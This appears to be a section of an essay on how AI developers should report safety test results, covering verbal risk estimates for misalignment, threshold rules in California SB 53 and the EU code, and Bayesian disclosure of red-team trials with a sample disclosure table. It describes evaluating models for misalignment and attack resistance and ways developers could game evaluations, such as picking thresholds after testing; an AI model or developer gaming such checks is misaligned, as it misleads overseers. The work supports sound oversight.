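Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to what the critics want. In it, Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives several supporting claims, including one based on experience with earlier models and one based on its assessment of the current models. These resemble a prior and a test result, but Anthropic grades them in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". One reader might take "unlikely" to mean 10% and another 30%. If a clean result then halved the odds, the first reader would end at about 5% and the second at about 18%.

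Changes in these estimates are just as hard to interpret. In the September system card, Anthropic moved its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

### What the rules ask for

METR's comparison of company policies also quotes two sets of rules about thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assess whether a model has reached them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

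The EU requirement always makes a company state a negative claim about its model, and clean results are an obvious way to support one. But the passages METR quotes set no minimum number of trials, confidence level or test sensitivity. On those passages alone, a developer could place a model below a tier after 100 clean trials as easily as after 10,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found several published claims that rested on too few trials.

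Regulators could build on the rules. For each threshold a developer has to publish, it could also publish the corresponding failure rate and the evidence that would show a model is below the threshold.

### What a developer should publish

A developer should first give the number of failures and trials as whole numbers, because readers can't calculate anything without them. It should also say what it counted as one trial and how many responses it collected per prompt. It needs to publish the scoring rule too, including how it treats partial successes and exploits that a second model helped to finish. Then a reader who disagrees with the developer's definition of a trial can redo the calculation.

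The stopping rule matters because developers often repair a system after testers find a failure and then test it again, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. The repaired system is new, so the old failures don't count directly against it. But the repair may block only the attacks that testers have already found. The developer should report how many rounds came before the one with no failures and whether the last round used new attacks. If the developer changed nothing between rounds, it should add up the failures from all of them.

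A developer that chooses its threshold after the test can always choose one that the model passes. After 0 failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.299%, so the developer could claim that its threshold had always been 0.3%. A record of the threshold dated before the test prevents this. The record should also explain why that failure rate on that test corresponds to a dangerous level of ability, which is usually the harder part to justify.

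The developer should state the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs, because few readers will work it out from the counts, and they may take "no harmful outputs were observed" to mean that the rate is zero. The developer should also state the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided, since both affect the figure. If prompts resemble one another, the developer should add a second bound that allows for the correlation.

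The developer should next state the test's sensitivity and describe the positive control used to measure it. According to Kaur, laboratories almost never report how often their procedures succeed against a positive control. Measuring this need not take much extra work. Anthropic already runs an automated attacker eight times on each of several models, giving it up to 400 calls and letting it go back and try again when blocked. If one of those models had weak safeguards and the attacker succeeded in all eight runs, the 95% lower bound on sensitivity for that control would be 69%. The developer should also estimate how often the procedure finds failures in acceptable models.

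Developers should state a prior in a form that readers can judge. Most readers can't picture Beta(0.224, 149), but they can consider whether a failure rate is as likely to be below 1 in 5,000 as above it. It is usually enough to give a median, a mean and a high percentile, the evidence for them, the date the developer fixed them, and the names or roles of the people who chose them. The developer should also disclose any informal attempts it made at the task before that date.

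The developer should then repeat the calculation with at least one standard prior and one that a sceptic might hold. If the priors lead to different decisions, the most useful number to report is the point at which the decision changes, because readers then only have to judge which side of it their own prior falls on.

Every release rule contains an assumption about how much worse a dangerous release is than a needless delay, even if nobody wrote it down. A 5% limit on the probability that the model is dangerous is odds of 1 to 19, so a company that uses it is treating a dangerous release as 19 times as bad as a needless delay. A 1% limit implies a ratio of 99. If the danger is a biological weapon, many people would consider 19 far too low, but they can't object to the ratio unless the company states it.

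### The likelihood or the posterior

Some of these items are facts about the test and others are beliefs, and there is a reasonable case for publishing only the facts. The developer would report how probable the clean result was under different hypotheses, and readers would combine that with their own priors. The developer has an interest in choosing a favourable prior, and others may repeat its posterior as if it were a measurement. A headline saying that a model has "a 1% chance of being dangerous" would probably leave out the assumption behind that figure.

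For a clean result with independent trials, this likelihood-only report would need to include only the number of trials and what the developer knows about correlation and sensitivity.

However, readers often lack the information they need to form a good prior. The developer knows how it trained the model, how earlier versions performed and what its staff saw in informal tests. Its decision to continue also relied on some belief about the risk, whether or not anyone put a number on it. If the developer publishes only the likelihood, outsiders can evaluate the test but not the decision. Collman and colleagues want developers to show the beliefs that they think justify continuing, so that others can criticise those beliefs.

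The worst choice is to publish the posterior alone. A 4% chance that a model is risky could come from a 10% prior and an informative test, or from a 4% prior and an uninformative one. Readers who have both the prior and the posterior can divide the posterior odds by the prior odds to get the likelihood ratio, then apply it to their own prior. Developers should therefore publish the prior and the posterior, and report the likelihood ratio as the test result and the posterior as the reason for their decision.

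### Objections to fuller disclosure

Exact numbers can make guesses look like measurements. This is a serious objection to publishing a single posterior, because two priors that fit the same expert judgements can lead to very different predictions. It is a weak objection to publishing counts, and it is not a reason to prefer words to numbers in general. Anthropic's judgement about novel biological and chemical weapons, which it holds "with some uncertainty", is still a guess, but readers cannot tell how uncertain Anthropic is. Collman and colleagues point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would halt. A developer with little confidence in its number can publish a wide range. If that range includes the release limit, the developer should say that the test did not settle the question.

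Developers have a better reason to withhold prompts, attack techniques and details of near-successes, which could help someone misuse the model. A public test set also soon becomes useless, because developers may train on it. But the number of trials and failures reveals almost nothing of that kind. Anthropic's card gives Gray Swan's counts and describes in general terms how Trajectory Labs split up its tasks, without providing a usable method. Developers can also publish the sensitivity of a test without explaining how they drew out the capability. For material that must stay secret, Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. A regulator or an auditor could also read the full report and confirm that the public version matches it.

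Disclosure could also change what developers test. If readers rank companies by their upper bounds, a company does better with 3,000 easy prompts, which give a bound of 0.1%, than with ten expert campaigns, which give 26%. Yet the campaigns may be far more likely to find a failure. Companies could also choose a positive control that is unusually easy to catch. Registering the plan in advance helps prevent companies from favoring easy prompts only if somebody checks that the plan is good. Kaur would have independent evaluators judge whether a test's design can support the claim the company wants to make.

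A company that reports an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate and a range of posteriors may seem less safe than a competitor that reports "no failures" from a smaller test. Companies therefore have a reason to say less when disclosure is voluntary, so requiring the same disclosure from all of them would work better.

### A model disclosure

The example below shows what an imaginary company could publish after 0 failures in 1,000 trials. The company's prior is the Beta(0.224, 149) distribution. The example is deliberately difficult because this prior and the standard priors lead to different decisions.

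| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | The model completed the dangerous task in 0 of 1,000 attempts. Each attempt used a separately written scenario and one response. Partial successes would have counted as failures of the test. |
| Stopping rule | The company fixed the number of attempts before testing. There were no earlier rounds, and it left out no results. |
| Threshold | A failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, recorded before testing with the reasons for it. |
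| Upper bound | 0.30%, one-sided, at 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent. This is above the threshold. |
| Sensitivity | The full procedure found the capability in 10 of 10 runs on a control model trained to have it, so its sensitivity on that model is at least 74% at 95% confidence. The tested model may be harder to catch. |
| Prior | Mean 0.15%, median 0.02%, and a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. Two outside experts set these figures before testing, using results from earlier models and easier tasks. |
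| Chance that the failure rate is above 0.1% | 4.8% with the company's prior, 16% with the Jeffreys prior and 37% with the uniform prior. |
| Chance of no failure in a million uses like the test | 22%, 3.2% and 0.1% with the same three priors. |
| Costs | The company requires the chance of exceeding the threshold to be below 5%, which treats a bad release as 19 times as costly as a needless delay. |
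| Decision | The result meets the 5% limit only with the company's own prior. The company will keep its extra safeguards until the model has completed 2,995 attempts without a failure, which would meet the limit with all three priors. |
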